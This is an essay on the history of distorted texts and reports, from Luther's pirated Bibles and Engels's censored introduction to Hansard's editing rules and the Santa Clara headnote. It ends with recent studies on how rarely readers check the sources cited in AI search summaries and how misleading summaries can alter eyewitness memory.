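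The early chains are more controversial. Ignaz Goldziher in 1890 and Joseph Schacht in 1950 argued that people had invented many of them, or extended them backwards to more respected names. Harald Motzki and others later compared the wording of each version with its chain. If the wordings branch in the same way as the chains, a forger would have had to fake both consistently. Motzki used this method to trace some reports to within about a century of Muhammad's death, which is earlier than Schacht thought possible but still leaves the first links unchecked.

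## How did printers and editors distort authors, and what was done about it?

A scribe's slip spoiled one manuscript and whatever later scribes copied from it. A compositor, the worker who set metal type letter by letter, could put the same slip into a thousand copies. But those copies were nearly identical, so a printer could list the errors by page and line, and every owner could correct the book from the same list. Historians often name an edition of the Roman poet Juvenal, printed in Venice in 1478, as the first with such a list, known as errata. (The copies were only nearly identical because printers often corrected the type partway through a run and sold the earlier sheets anyway.)

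Readers also corrected printed books. In 1498 a printer of Antonio Mancinelli's verses on figures of speech printed one page twice and left another out. The Newberry Library's *Printer's Errors* describes an owner who found the missing text elsewhere, copied it into the margin, and added that nobody should blame the author. The printer had noticed the mistake too. In some copies he changed the mark at the foot of the repeated page, which showed binders the order of the sheets, but left the wrong text above it.

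Larger printing houses employed a corrector to catch errors before the print run began. Fyfe's *Electronic Errata* describes how a "reading boy" read the manuscript aloud, pronouncing the punctuation and using a sing-song voice for capitals and italics, while the corrector followed the printed proof. The compositor could not be trusted to check the proof alone because he had to fix his mistakes in his own time, which gave him a reason to overlook them. This check compared the proof with the author's manuscript before any reader saw the text, which few later remedies did. However, compositors also tidied spelling and punctuation without telling anyone, so a proof that passed was not an exact copy of the manuscript.

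### Luther's mark

In August 1521 Martin Luther wished he had never sent anything in German to the press. *Profit Hungry Printers* (Brown, 1992) quotes his complaint that printers worked "poorly, carelessly, and confusedly". He was complaining about his own printer, but reprints by other printers gave him more trouble. No copyright covered the German lands, so a printer in Augsburg or Basel could buy one copy and reprint it. In 1525 Luther wrote that reprinters rushed so much that he no longer recognised his own books, in which words were missing, moved or falsified.

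By then Luther had tried printing marks in his books to identify genuine copies. History News Network's *What's in a Coat-of-Arms?* traces this practice to booksellers who pirated one of his Bible manuscripts before his own printers could publish it. In 1524 Luther and the painter Lucas Cranach, who part-owned the press, designed a mark showing a lamb that holds a flag while its blood runs into a chalice. The Library of Trinity College Dublin's *Das Allte Testament deutsch* has the lamb on its closing page, next to a rose with the initials M.L. In a note printed with the marks, Luther told readers that they proved the book had passed through his hands.

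The mark certified an edition as a whole, and a counterfeiter could copy it as easily as the text. Counterfeiters already copied other signs of origin. Pitts Theology Library's *How to Identify Counterfeits?* describes books with "Wittenberg" on the title page that were printed in other cities. One, a tract on marriage, gives Nuremberg at the back as the place of printing. Another, a reply to Henry VIII, opens with a decorated letter E that belonged to a printer in Basel. Librarians can spot this because they have other books to compare, but few sixteenth-century buyers had them. Some counterfeiters also copied Cranach's decorative borders, according to the library's *Printing the Reformation*.

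The scale of reprinting also made it harder for Luther to protect his text. LSTC, a Lutheran seminary in Chicago, counts 13 editions of the complete German Bible from Luther's printer Hans Lufft during Luther's lifetime and 253 from outside Wittenberg, though so large a total probably includes partial Bibles. Some reprints added other people's translations. In 1541 Luther put a warning to printers in the Bible itself. Kawohl (2008), in *Commentary on Martin Luther's "Warning to the Printers"*, finds three arguments in it, namely that greed is a sin, that reprinting is a kind of robbery, and that reprinters are inaccurate. Kawohl also points out that reprints did a great deal to spread the Reformation, so Luther gained readers from the practice he attacked. Complaints continued after Luther's death. In 1569 Lufft published Walther's *Bericht Von dem falschen nachdrucken der Deudschen Biblien*,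 a report on false reprints of the German Bible, though Lufft had a commercial interest in the matter because he sold the genuine edition.

An accurate reprint could also reproduce wording that Luther had since changed. His 1534 Bible had the "wind of God" moving over the water in Genesis, and in 1541 he changed this to the "Spirit of God". A reader who wanted his considered view therefore needed to know the text's date as well as its origin.

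### The Wicked Bible

In 1631 the king's printers in London, Robert Barker and Martin Lucas, published a Bible with the commandment "Thou shalt commit adultery." They had left out the word "not" in a text of nearly 800,000 words. William Laud, the bishop of London, told Charles I, and a church court recalled the edition and fined the printers £300. Barker's name continued to appear on Bibles as the king's printer, although many accounts say the two men lost their licence. Some writers have suspected sabotage by a rival who had fought Barker for years over the royal office, but nobody has proved it. The archbishop of Canterbury, George Abbot, blamed poor workmanship. He remembered when the best Bibles had learned correctors, and complained that boys now set the type and ignorant men checked it.

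The error reversed the commandment's meaning, but it probably misled nobody, because every reader knew the correct wording. Errors that leave a plausible sentence are more dangerous. If a printer had dropped "probably" from Ortega and Lind's sentence about the cigarette tax, readers would not have noticed.

### Shakespeare's "stolen" copies

In 1623, seven years after Shakespeare's death, the actors John Heminges and Henry Condell published 36 of his plays in one large volume, the First Folio. Their preface warned that readers had previously been cheated with "stolne, and surreptitious copies, maimed, and deformed". They meant the quartos, small books that each contained a single play. In the 1603 quarto of *Hamlet*, for example, the most famous speech begins "To be, or not to be, I there's the point". The remedy was to publish a better text, and within two years a much longer quarto had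 replaced that one, advertised as following "the true and perfect Coppie".

Heminges and Condell were selling an expensive book, and in the same preface they urged readers, "what ever you do, Buy." Their printers also set several plays, including *Much Ado About Nothing*, from existing quartos. In 1909 the bibliographer A. W. Pollard argued that their charge covered only a few "bad" quartos. Scholars then explained many of these as the work of actors who had reconstructed plays from memory. But when Laurie Maguire examined 41 suspect texts in 1996, she found a strong case for this in only a handful.

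The Folio also has errors. Van Mierlo (2025), in *Scholarly Editing in Perspective*, gives the example of the dying Falstaff, whose nose is "as sharpe as a Pen, and Table of green field". The quarto lacks the clause, so no other copy can show what Shakespeare wrote. Most modern readers know the line as "a babbled of green fields", which is an eighteenth-century editor's guess. Other editors of that century rewrote lines simply because they thought Shakespeare incapable of a bad one and, like Rufinus with Origen, corrupted the text while believing they were restoring it.

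### Engels's introduction

In March 1895 Friedrich Engels wrote an introduction to a reissue of Karl Marx's articles on the French revolution of 1848. He argued that modern armies had made old-style street fighting on barricades largely hopeless and that German socialists were doing far better by winning votes. But he did not rule out force, and answered "Certainly not" to his own question of whether street fighting would play no further role.

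The German parliament was then considering a bill against subversion, and the party's leaders in Berlin worried that prosecutors would use the text. In his *Letter to Karl Kautsky, March 25, 1895*, Engels told Kautsky, who edited the party's theoretical journal, that the introduction had "suffered to some extent" from objections he had felt obliged to take into account. The notes to Engels's *Introduction to Karl Marx's The Class Struggles in France 1848 to 1850* mark several passages missing from the journal and from the book.

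| What Engels wrote | What the 1895 printings did | How it changed his position |
|---|---|---|
| The party should keep growing and save its "shock force" for "the decisive day". | They kept the growth and cut the rest. | Growth became the aim instead of a preparation. |
| A clash with the army would delay "the decisive combat". | They changed "decisive combat" to "decision". | A fight could now be an election. |
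| If the rulers broke the constitution, the party would be free to act as it pleased. | They kept a general remark about broken contracts and cut its application to the party. | A threat became a point of law. |
| Socialists everywhere had stopped launching unprepared attacks. | They cut it. | A sign of caution disappeared. |

The last cut made Engels sound, if anything, less peaceful, so the aim was probably to remove all talk of attacks, whether it favored or opposed them.

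The party newspaper *Vorwärts* then did worse by printing an extract without telling Engels. In the letter published as *Engels To Kautsky*, he protested that it made him "a peaceful worshipper of legality at any price". Two days later he wrote to the French socialist Paul Lafargue, in a letter included in *Marx-Engels Correspondence 1895*, that he recommended these tactics "only for the Germany of today", with a proviso, and that they might be useless there tomorrow. The extract misrepresented him by leaving out the proviso and the limit to present-day Germany, even though every sentence in it could have been his own.

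Engels expected the journal's version to correct the impression, but that version had cuts too. He died in August. The party did not publish the full text, even though Parliament had rejected the bill in May and the reason for caution had gone. According to Left-dis, a partisan website, people came to call the introduction his political testament, and the Russian scholar David Ryazanov eventually photographed the manuscript and printed the missing passages. By then it was the mid-1920s, and Rosa Luxemburg, who had treated the introduction as a turning point for the German labour movement and argued with it at length, had been dead for several years.

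The case also makes an author's consent harder to use as a test of faithfulness. Engels accepted some of the changes, but only under pressure. The manuscript is better evidence of what he thought than the printed version, which reflects what he was willing to say in March 1895.

### Nietzsche's notebooks

Friedrich Nietzsche collapsed in January 1889 and never wrote again. His sister, Elisabeth Förster-Nietzsche, took control of his papers, and in 1901 her archive published *The Will to Power*, with 483 numbered sections drawn from his notebooks. A 1906 edition had 1,067. The editors presented the book as his main philosophical work. Nietzsche had planned a book with this title, but he drafted many outlines and gave up the project in 1888. The editors chose an outline from 1887, sorted the notes under its headings, and split or combined some of the notes.

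Most of the words were his, but others put them in order and made them look like a finished book. Suppose Lind wrote "The tax would work on adults" in a notebook, meaning to argue against it the next day. Without changing a word, an editor who filed the note under "Conclusions" would make her appear to hold the view she meant to argue against.

In the 1960s two Italian scholars, Giorgio Colli and Mazzino Montinari, wanted to translate Nietzsche and found no German text they could trust. Montinari went to the archive in Weimar, and in 1967 they began to publish a critical edition that prints the notes in the order of the notebooks. It separates outlines from drafts and identifies passages that Nietzsche had copied from other people's books. Montinari found that some of these, including extracts from Tolstoy, had appeared in *The Will to Power* as Nietzsche's own thoughts.

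This remedy worked because Nietzsche's notebooks survived, whereas most of Origen's Greek is lost. Readers can see what Nietzsche wrote, but not which notes he would have stood by. Martin Heidegger thought Nietzsche's real philosophy was in the notes, while other readers rely on the books Nietzsche chose to publish.

### Licences, guilds and the first copyright law

Authorities occasionally required accuracy. In 1479 the prince-bishop of Würzburg gave three printers a privilege, or exclusive right, to print his diocese's prayer book. Kawohl's *Commentary on Privilege of the Prince-Bishop of Würzburg* explains that the bishop wanted a correct and uniform text, and traces copyright, trademarks and censorship alike to such grants.

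In England, from 1557, almost nobody could print outside the Stationers' Company, the London booksellers' guild. A member who entered a title in its register could stop other members from publishing it, but the author had no such right. In 1624 the poet George Wither complained that a stationer who got hold of a manuscript would print it with or without the author's consent, under any title he liked. The register therefore protected whoever entered a text first, even if the text was corrupt. Official licensers read books before publication, but they checked for heresy and sedition rather than faithfulness to the author's text. A monopoly could have paid for good correctors, but it didn't guarantee accurate printing, since the Wicked Bible was printed under one.

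Licensing lapsed in 1695. The Statute of Anne, which took effect in 1710, gave authors or whoever bought their rights 14 years of control over printing, renewable once if the author was still alive. It punished unauthorised copying but set no standard of accuracy, so a bookseller who owned the rights could print the text as carelessly as before. In *Gyles v. Wilcox* (1740), Lord Hardwicke held that a genuine abridgement was a new book and did not need the owner's permission.

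In *Millar v. Taylor* (1769), the judge Lord Mansfield argued for permanent copyright partly because an author without it could not prevent additions, withdraw errors or cancel a faulty edition. The House of Lords rejected permanent copyright five years later, so authors lost control over their wording when the copyright expired, and often sooner, when they sold it.

### Kant and the author's name

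Immanuel Kant began from speech instead of property. His essay, now usually known in English as *On the wrongfulness of unauthorized publication of books*, appeared in a Berlin monthly in May 1785. In the older translation, *Of The Injustice of Counterfeiting Books*, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A book is an instrument for delivering a speech from the author to the public.
2. A publisher therefore speaks in the author's name and makes the author answerable for what the book contains.
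3. Buying a copy gives the buyer rights over a thing, but it cannot give anyone the right to make another person answerable for a speech. Only the author's authority can do that.
4. A reprinter without that authority conducts the author's business against the author's will, and owes compensation.

Kant thought the compensation belonged to the authorised publisher, since the author had already handed over the right to publish. He objected to any unauthorised reprint, even one that was correct to the letter. But his argument applies even more strongly to distorted editions, because they make authors answer for things they never said. Kant himself held that if a publisher issued a dead author's work "mutilated or falsified", the public could demand a proper edition. He also held that someone who abridged or reworked a book could publish the result, but only under their own name.

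The essay's free online edition follows a 1798 translation, with "some changes or clarifications" by the volunteer who prepared it. He put some of his additions in square brackets, but readers cannot tell whether he marked them all.

German lawyers mostly ignored Kant's theory. Kawohl explains in *Commentary on Kant's essay "On the Injustice of Reprinting Books" (1785)* that the next generation of authors wanted to live by writing and found the idea of property more useful. Prussia's law code of 1794 protected publishers. In 1907 the jurist Josef Kohler dismissed Kant's idea as the "fantastic concoction of a wholly unjuristic mind". Kant had a personal interest in the matter because printers often pirated his books. One of them even claimed an imperial privilege, so a claim of official approval did not guarantee that an edition was authorized.

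### The right of integrity

The law dealt with distortion directly in 1928, when the countries of the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, added article 6bis. It lets authors object to any distortion or mutilation of a work that would harm their honour or reputation, even after they have sold the copyright. This right of integrity would have suited Engels, whose complaint was not about money. But an author has to show harm to honour or reputation as well as a change of meaning. The right also protects the work itself, so it applies much more clearly to a cut edition than to a bad summary in someone else's words.

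The United States had not joined the convention when the comedy group Monty Python sued the broadcaster ABC. In October 1975 ABC had shown three of the group's half-hour programmes as one special, cutting 24 of the 90 minutes to make room for advertisements and avoid offence. In one sketch ABC cut the moment when a mother pours a bucket of water over the father to stop him reciting rude words, so he is suddenly soaked without explanation. The trial judge agreed that the cuts damaged the work but let ABC show a second special in December, with a statement that the group dissociated itself from the editing. An appeal panel reduced this to a notice that ABC had edited the programme.

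In *Gilliam v. American Broadcasting Companies* (1976), the appeal court sided with the group, holding that ABC had probably exceeded its licence and that showing a mutilated version under the group's name could misrepresent who had made it. The second ground is close to Kant's. Judge Gurfein agreed with the result but doubted that ground, because he thought it would be enough to label the edit clearly as not approved by the group. His approach would be easier for broadcasters, but viewers would not have learned about the bucket from such a label.

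### Critical editions

Courts can stop a distorted version, but scholars still have to establish the right one. To make a critical edition, they compare all the surviving versions of a work, much as editors of manuscripts do, and record the evidence for their choices. Van Mierlo describes the method W. W. Greg set out in 1950, which became dominant for English literature. The editor picks a base text, judges each disagreement between versions on its merits, and follows the base text when the evidence is evenly balanced. The result may match no earlier copy, so the editor must record every change.

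Suppose that Ortega and Lind's typescript had "probably reduced", that a journal dropped "probably", and that a later reprint restored it. The edition would print "probably reduced" with a note such as:

probably] typescript, reprint; *omitted* journal

A reader who suspects that the economists removed the word themselves while checking the journal's proofs can then see the evidence and disagree with the editor.

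Greg's method is meant to recover what the author intended. In *A Critique of Modern Textual Criticism* (1983), Jerome McGann objected that authors do not make literary works alone. Publishers, printers and friends help to shape them, often with the author's approval, and the public responds to the text it gets, including its typeface and format. On this view, removing everyone's contribution except the author's produces a book that never existed. A historian of the cigarette tax, for example, needs the journal's unqualified "reduced" if ministers acted on it.

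G. Thomas Tanselle, the best-known defender of Greg's approach, replied that what an author meant is a legitimate historical question, and that studying what the public read does not answer it. This reply is convincing for anyone reporting an author's position. The shortened Engels text influenced socialists for a generation, so historians should study it, but quoting it as his settled view would repeat the mistake. An edition can serve both purposes by printing one version and marking where the other differs, as the bracketed notes in Engels's introduction do.

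### How long did correction take?

Correctors, licensers and Luther's mark were remedies applied before a reader opened the book, while most others came afterwards. Of these three, only correctors compared the new text with the author's own.

| Case | Distorted version | Correction | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monty Python | October 1975 | Court stops further broadcasts, June 1976 | About 9 months |
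| Wicked Bible | 1631 | Recall and fine | About a year |
| *Hamlet* | 1603 | Longer quarto, 1604–5 | 1 to 2 years |
| Engels | 1895 | Ryazanov prints the missing passages | About 30 years |
| Nietzsche | 1901 | Critical edition begins, 1967 | 66 years |

These cases are famous partly because someone corrected them, so we can infer little from them about how often distortions last. Correction was probably faster when people who wanted the accurate text had access to it. Monty Python were alive and had their own scripts, and anyone in London could check one Bible against another. In the two slow cases, the people who controlled the manuscripts had an interest in the distorted version. Corrections didn't fix copies already sold, and publishers still sell *The Will to Power* in the arrangement that Nietzsche's sister approved.

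## How did reports of speeches and judgments become trustworthy?

People who reported speeches and court judgments had to shorten and reword what they heard, which makes their work the closest historical parallel to AI summary. Scribes and printers were supposed to reproduce every word. By that standard, every useful cut in a report would be an error, and a transcript full of false starts would be better than one without them. Listeners barely notice false starts, but they make a printed page hard to follow. Reporters needed a rule about which changes were acceptable, and readers needed some assurance that reporters had followed it.

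### Johnson's debates

For most of the eighteenth century, the British Parliament banned reports of its debates. Members wanted privacy, but they also complained that reports misstated what they had said. *The History of Hansard*, by Vice and Farrell, quotes the prime minister, Robert Walpole, protesting in 1738 that reports made him "speak the very reverse of what he meant". The House of Commons responded by extending the ban to the months when it wasn't sitting. This made accurate reporting harder, because a reporter working in secret could not ask a speaker to check the text.

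Magazines evaded the ban by pretending to print fiction. From June 1738 the *Gentleman's Magazine* carried debates from the "Senate of Magna Lilliputia", a country borrowed from *Gulliver's Travels*, with Walpole as "Waleup". Samuel Johnson wrote the speeches that appeared between July 1741 and March 1744, according to Blackwell's description of the modern edition.

In *Speech in the British Hansard*, Alexander (2023) quotes Johnson's account of how he worked. The magazine's publisher had an arrangement with the doorkeepers, and his men brought back the subject of the debate, the speakers' names and sides, the order in which they spoke, and some notes of their arguments. Johnson, who had been in the gallery only once, composed the speeches from this material.

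Johnson therefore had each speaker's stance but had to invent most of the words, much as a chatbot does when it writes quotations for an article it couldn't open. Readers could not tell that he had done this. Years later, when a dinner guest praised a speech attributed to William Pitt the Elder as better than anything by Demosthenes, Johnson replied that he had written it in a garret. He also admitted taking care that "the Whig dogs should not have the best of it".

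### From newspaper cuttings to an official report

In 1771 the Commons tried to arrest two newspaper printers. The City of London's magistrates protected them, the Commons jailed two of the magistrates, and the public sided with the newspapers. After that Parliament gradually stopped enforcing its ban on reporting debates, but reporters still worked in poor conditions. When the reporter John Payne Collier had to apologise for a serious misreport in 1819, he explained that people kept walking past his seat and that a stranger had misinformed him. He also had to hand each slip of notes to the printer as soon as he finished it, which left him no time to think.

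William Cobbett started the series now called Hansard with the debates of 1803, and his printer, Thomas Curson Hansard, took it over in 1812. For decades it had no reporters of its own, and its editors combined newspaper reports with members' notes and corrections. Alexander compared several versions of an 1840 speech by Lord Palmerston and found that Hansard had copied the *Morning Chronicle* word for word, apart from small changes of style. Most speeches appeared as third-person summaries, and until the late 1880s the word "I" was less than a third as common as in the official reports after 1909. Thomas Hansard's son told a parliamentary committee in 1862 that he answered for the good faith of the reports, "not for their literal accuracy".

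Better reporting was possible but cost too much. From 1828 Hansard's rival, the *Mirror of Parliament*, paid shorthand writers, including the young Charles Dickens, and printed speeches more fully and in the first person. It closed in 1841. Newspapers sent reporters only to debates their readers would enjoy, so Hansard, which copied from them, had little on dull subjects or on debates after midnight. Parliament began to subsidise Hansard in 1877 and later hired a series of contractors, who could cut a speech to a third of its length. Several of these firms failed. In 1909 each House set up its own reporting staff, and Hansard became the Official Report.

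### What Hansard's reporters may change

Hansard, the Official Report, still uses a definition it took from a committee of 1893. The definition says that a full report, "though not strictly verbatim, is substantially the verbatim report". Reporters may omit repetitions and redundancies and correct obvious mistakes, but they must not leave out anything that adds to the meaning or illustrates the argument.

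Suppose Lind were an MP and told the Commons, "Well, the tax, I mean the tax probably, it probably reduced teenage smoking in our sample, and we are actually doubtful that it would work on adults." A reporter could print, "The tax probably reduced teenage smoking in our sample, and we doubt that it would work on adults." Cutting both uses of "probably", or cutting "in our sample", would break the rule.

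Phrases like "I think" are harder to edit. Alexander, who has watched Hansard's reporters at work, says they often remove those that are only a habit of speech but take care to keep those that express real uncertainty, sometimes consulting colleagues before deciding. They also keep repetition that makes a point. Although debates are recorded, a reporter still attends in person because microphones and cameras miss interruptions and gestures.

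Members may ask for corrections, within limits. In February 1955 the MP Woodrow Wyatt asked whether the Royal Air Force had no modern fighter fit for service. The junior air minister, George Ward, answered, "It is not quite true." Ward's office asked for a change, a reporter allowed it, and the next morning's report had "They are not correct". Wyatt objected that this turned a damaging admission into a denial. The Speaker ruled (Hansard, 1955) that members could improve the grammar, syntax or clarity of their words but not materially alter the sense. Ward apologised and agreed to restore the original.

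A correction can also make someone else look foolish. In 1929 an MP complained that a minister had changed his own figures in the report, which made the MP's follow-up questions, based on the old figures, "positively ridiculous". In the House of Commons Procedure Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), Hansard's editor, Jack Homer, says he would quietly fix a member's slip about the day of a constituent's hundredth birthday, but would refuse to fix a slip in a question if a minister had already answered it as asked.

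Errors of fact are treated differently, because a faithful report has to include them. Ministers have had a corrections page since 2007, and in April 2024 the Speaker announced that all MPs could submit written corrections, according to Parallel Parliament (2024), a website that republishes debates. The mistaken words stay in the report, with a footnote and a link to the correction. Members can't use this system to revise an opinion. The House of Commons Procedure Committee's *Correcting the record* (2023) quotes a minister as saying that they must not be able to "correct stupidity" this way.

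The same inquiry heard that readers spent an average of one minute on Hansard and that the links to corrections looked like computer code, and many readers therefore probably missed them. The record is also open to interference. *Unfit for Hansard?* (Feldman, 2025) describes how the Speaker ordered the removal of two remarks in 2008 that members had made from their seats.

Other parliaments set a stricter standard where the risk is greater. Under the Parliament of Australia's *Hansard Mission Statement*, reporters must record politically sensitive subjects more strictly verbatim, and should keep committee witnesses' exact words even when the wording is confusing.

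### Private law reports

English judges are expected to follow earlier decisions, so a bad report could change the law. Until 1865 most reports were private ventures by barristers. In *Stilk v Myrick* (1809), sailors sued for extra wages that their captain had promised after two of the crew deserted. Two barristers, John Campbell and Isaac Espinasse, reported that the sailors lost but gave different reasons. In Campbell's version, the sailors had given nothing new in return for the promise, a rule that could apply to any contract. In Espinasse's, the judge relied on a public policy that covers far fewer people, which was to stop crews from extorting money from captains at sea.

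*The birth of law reporting*, a history by the council that now publishes England's main law reports (ICLR), attributes such contradictions to the way barristers worked. They made notes in court and wrote them up later, and nobody formally checked the result. Reporters also chose which cases to publish. Campbell later recalled leaving out rulings by the judge Ellenborough that he thought were wrong, until he had a drawer full of "bad Ellenborough law".

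Espinasse became the standard example of a bad reporter. Lawyers joked that he was hard of hearing and "heard one half of a case and reported the other". The joke may be unfair. *The Origin and Effect of the Nisi Prius Reports*, a study of reports of trials like this one, found only two earlier scholarly articles on the subject, so his reputation seems to rest more on judges' remarks than on systematic comparison. Even an undeserved reputation mattered, because a court that disliked a precedent could avoid it by casting doubt on the report, according to The Open University's *The Incorporated Council of Law Reporting*.

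In 1863 a barrister, W. T. S. Daniel, began a campaign to reform law reporting. A meeting of the Bar backed him the following year, and in 1865 the profession set up a council to publish reports at a moderate price and under the profession's control. The council had no monopoly, but its reports prevailed through better checking and, eventually, a rule made by the courts. LexisNexis, which sells access to the reports, says in *ICLR* that a barrister or solicitor attends court for each case and sends the report to the judge for approval before publication. Lawyers in the High Court and Court of Appeal must cite the version in the council's Law Reports if there is one.

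### The headnote in Santa Clara

American law reports begin with a headnote or syllabus, a short summary that lets lawyers see what a case decided without reading all of it. In 1886 one of these summaries credited the U.S. Supreme Court with a decision it had not made.

The case, *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad*, concerned taxes. California let most owners deduct a mortgage from the taxable value of their property but did not let railroads do so. The railroads argued that this violated the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids a state to deny any "person" the equal protection of the laws. The argument could succeed only if a corporation counted as a person. The Court held, in an opinion by Justice Harlan, that state officials had wrongly included the fences beside the tracks in their valuation, that nobody could separate the value of the fences from the rest, and that the tax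 therefore failed. Since this settled the case, the Court said it did not need to decide the constitutional issue, and it did not rule on whether a corporation was a person.

The headnote, written by the Court's reporter, J. C. Bancroft Davis, nevertheless began by stating that the defendant corporations were persons under the amendment. Davis had a basis for this, because Chief Justice Waite had said before arguments began that the Court did not wish to hear about the question, since all the justices thought the amendment applied to these corporations. Davis printed Waite's remark too.

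The Constitutional Accountability Center's *Corporate Accountability* notes that Davis had once been president of a railway, and says he "took it upon himself" to publish the remark. The center is a campaigning body, and surviving letters suggest a more innocent explanation. Davis asked Chief Justice Waite whether he had recorded the remark correctly. Waite could have stopped the error then, but he replied that the wording was accurate enough and left Davis to decide whether to include it, "inasmuch as we avoided meeting the constitutional question".

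The mistake was to present an opinion as a holding, a ruling that decides the case and binds later courts. Judges normally give reasons for a holding, and lawyers can test its limits against those reasons. Waite gave none for his remark. Three years later, in *Minneapolis & St. Louis Railway v. Beckwith*, the Court wrote that it had "so held" in *Santa Clara*. Companies later used the amendment against state taxes and regulations. In a 1949 dissent, Justice Douglas was still complaining that the Court had never justified the rule.

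It is uncertain how much of this the headnote caused. *Karlan's Court*, an essay on the case, describes the justices as having "casually affirmed" the railroad's argument, and a lower court had already accepted it in the same dispute. The doctrine might well have reached the Court's opinions without the headnote, but an opinion would then have had to argue for it.

### Detroit Timber

Twenty years after *Santa Clara*, the Court addressed the status of headnotes in *United States v. Detroit Timber & Lumber Co.* (1906). A lawyer in that case relied on *Hawley v. Diller*, an earlier case for which Davis had also been the reporter. According to the Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, the lawyer used the reporter's headnote, which suited him better than the opinion did. The Court replied that a headnote "is not the work of the court" and gives only the reporter's understanding of a decision. It added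 that this one misinterpreted the scope of *Hawley*.

The Court acknowledged that some states had a different rule. Where a statute makes judges responsible for the headnote, lawyers can reasonably treat it as the court's own statement. The Supreme Court left the writing of headnotes to its reporter, and its syllabuses now carry a notice, citing *Detroit Timber*, that the syllabus "constitutes no part of the opinion of the Court". The notice tells readers who wrote the summary and which text to follow, though it doesn't make the summary more accurate. The full opinion comes directly after the syllabus.

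### Quotation in the press

Journalists' interviews have no official record. In *Masson*, the libel case over Janet Malcolm's quotations from a psychoanalyst, a lower court accepted altered quotations if they were a "rational interpretation" of what he said. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that test, but it also refused to treat every deliberate alteration as a falsehood. Interviewers often reconstruct remarks from notes, and even those with a tape usually tidy the grammar. According to New York Law Journal commentary on the case, most journalists change quotations "a great deal of the time". A word-for-word standard would treat nearly all of them as liars without protecting anyone's reputation.

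The Court therefore counted only material changes in meaning. If Ortega said that the tax "probably cut" teenage smoking, a newspaper could quote "probably reduced" without harm, but "obviously reduced" would strengthen the claim and make Ortega sound arrogant.

A later case, *Price v. Stossel*, applied this test to a quotation with no altered words. A television programme showed a preacher, Frederick Price, apparently boasting about his wealth, but in the full sermon he was speaking as an imaginary character. The trial judge thought the clip substantially true because Price was rich. According to LexPlug's summary of the appeal, the judge should have compared the clip with the sermon, which tests faithfulness, rather than with Price's actual wealth, which tests factual accuracy.

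Libel law is still a weak guarantee of faithful quotation. It protects reputation, as the right of integrity does, and a public figure must also prove that the writer knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*, the jury at a second trial found some of the quotations false and one defamatory, but none written recklessly, so Masson lost. In 1995, after the verdict, Malcolm said she had found a missing notebook containing three of the disputed quotations.

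### What each system supplied

| System | Full record | Who answered for the report | Speaker's chance to correct | Text that prevailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson's debates | None | Nobody openly | None | None |
| Hansard since 1909 | Shorthand notes, later recordings | The editor and staff of each House | Wording soon after the speech; facts in a linked note | The Official Report |
| Private law reports | The barrister's own notes | A named barrister | No regular one | Whichever report the judge trusted |
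| The Law Reports since 1865 | Reporter's notes and the judgment | The council and its reporters | Judge approves the report | The Law Reports |
| Supreme Court syllabus since 1906 | The printed opinion | The Reporter of Decisions | The Court can write a clearer opinion | The opinion |
| Press quotation since *Masson* | Tapes or notes, if the journalist kept them | The journalist and publisher | A complaint or a lawsuit | None in advance; a court compares the versions |

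A reporter's name was useful even when the report was bad. Lawyers cited private reports by the reporter's name, so a judge who saw "Espinasse" knew to be careful, while readers of the *Gentleman's Magazine* had no such warning about Johnson's reports. Letting speakers correct a report helps fix mishearings, but Ward's case shows why somebody else must have the final say.

*Santa Clara* had most of these safeguards. The opinion was in print, everyone knew who the reporter was, and the chief justice had seen the disputed remark before publication. But lawyers lacked a clear statement that the opinion overrode the headnote. By the time *Detroit Timber* supplied one, the Court had repeated the headnote's claim in its own opinions, which the new rule did not cover.

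## Can readers or software catch a misstatement?

Readers can check most AI search summaries against linked sources, much as a lawyer can check a U.S. Supreme Court syllabus against the opinion printed after it, but they seldom follow the links. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) tracked a panel of Google users and found that only 1% of visits to a page with an AI Overview led to a click on a source the overview cited. Users clicked a search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an overview. Much of this is harmless, since someone who wants to know when a shop closes has little reason to read further. But the audience is large. Roughly 60% of Americans said they read such summaries, according to a June 2026 Pew Research Center report cited in *Frame-Checking Generative AI’s Role in Transmitting News* (Voitl and Roth, 2026).

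Chatbot users check references somewhat more often. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) compared several chatbots and found that ChatGPT users checked the most, hovering over references about 22% of the time and clicking on them about 12% of the time. Users were satisfied even with Qwen, whose references were less accurate.

Checking an overview's sources also takes far longer than reading the overview. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) collected Google's overviews for 3,481 medical questions. They averaged 283 words, which takes just over a minute to read at 240 words a minute. Of these overviews, 327 cited no sources, and the rest cited 8.5 on average. If each cited page took two minutes to check, checking them all would take 17 minutes.

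Readers can't check an answer by counting its links instead of opening them. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that GPT-5 had the second-highest citation rate of six models but ranked fifth for accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest citation rate and ranked third. Changing how a chatbot displays its sources may not help much either. In *Seeing to Think?* (2026), people wrote essays with a chatbot that displayed its sources in one of four ways, and every group cited about the same number of sources (5.4 to 5.5).

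### Remembering the summary instead of the event

People can miss an error in a summary of an event they witnessed. Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, used two animated clips of the same accident, in which a red car turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian. The clips differ only in whether the junction has a stop sign or a yield sign. ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite were told to be factual and neutral, and each summarised each clip five times. Of the 20 summaries, 19 did not mention that the car hit anyone. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), a detailed blog post about the study, adds that each summary contained 7 to 21 mistakes.

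Because the source was video, these error rates are weak evidence about summaries of articles. The second half of the study is more relevant because it tested whether people notice a wrong summary. The researchers showed one of the clips to 328 people. A day or two later, each person read a summary and answered 12 two-choice questions. The researchers had edited some summaries to name the wrong sign. Among people who read an accurate summary, 83.6% chose the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those who read a misleading one. According to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026), neither being told that AI had written the summary nor having a low opinion of AI protected people from being misled.

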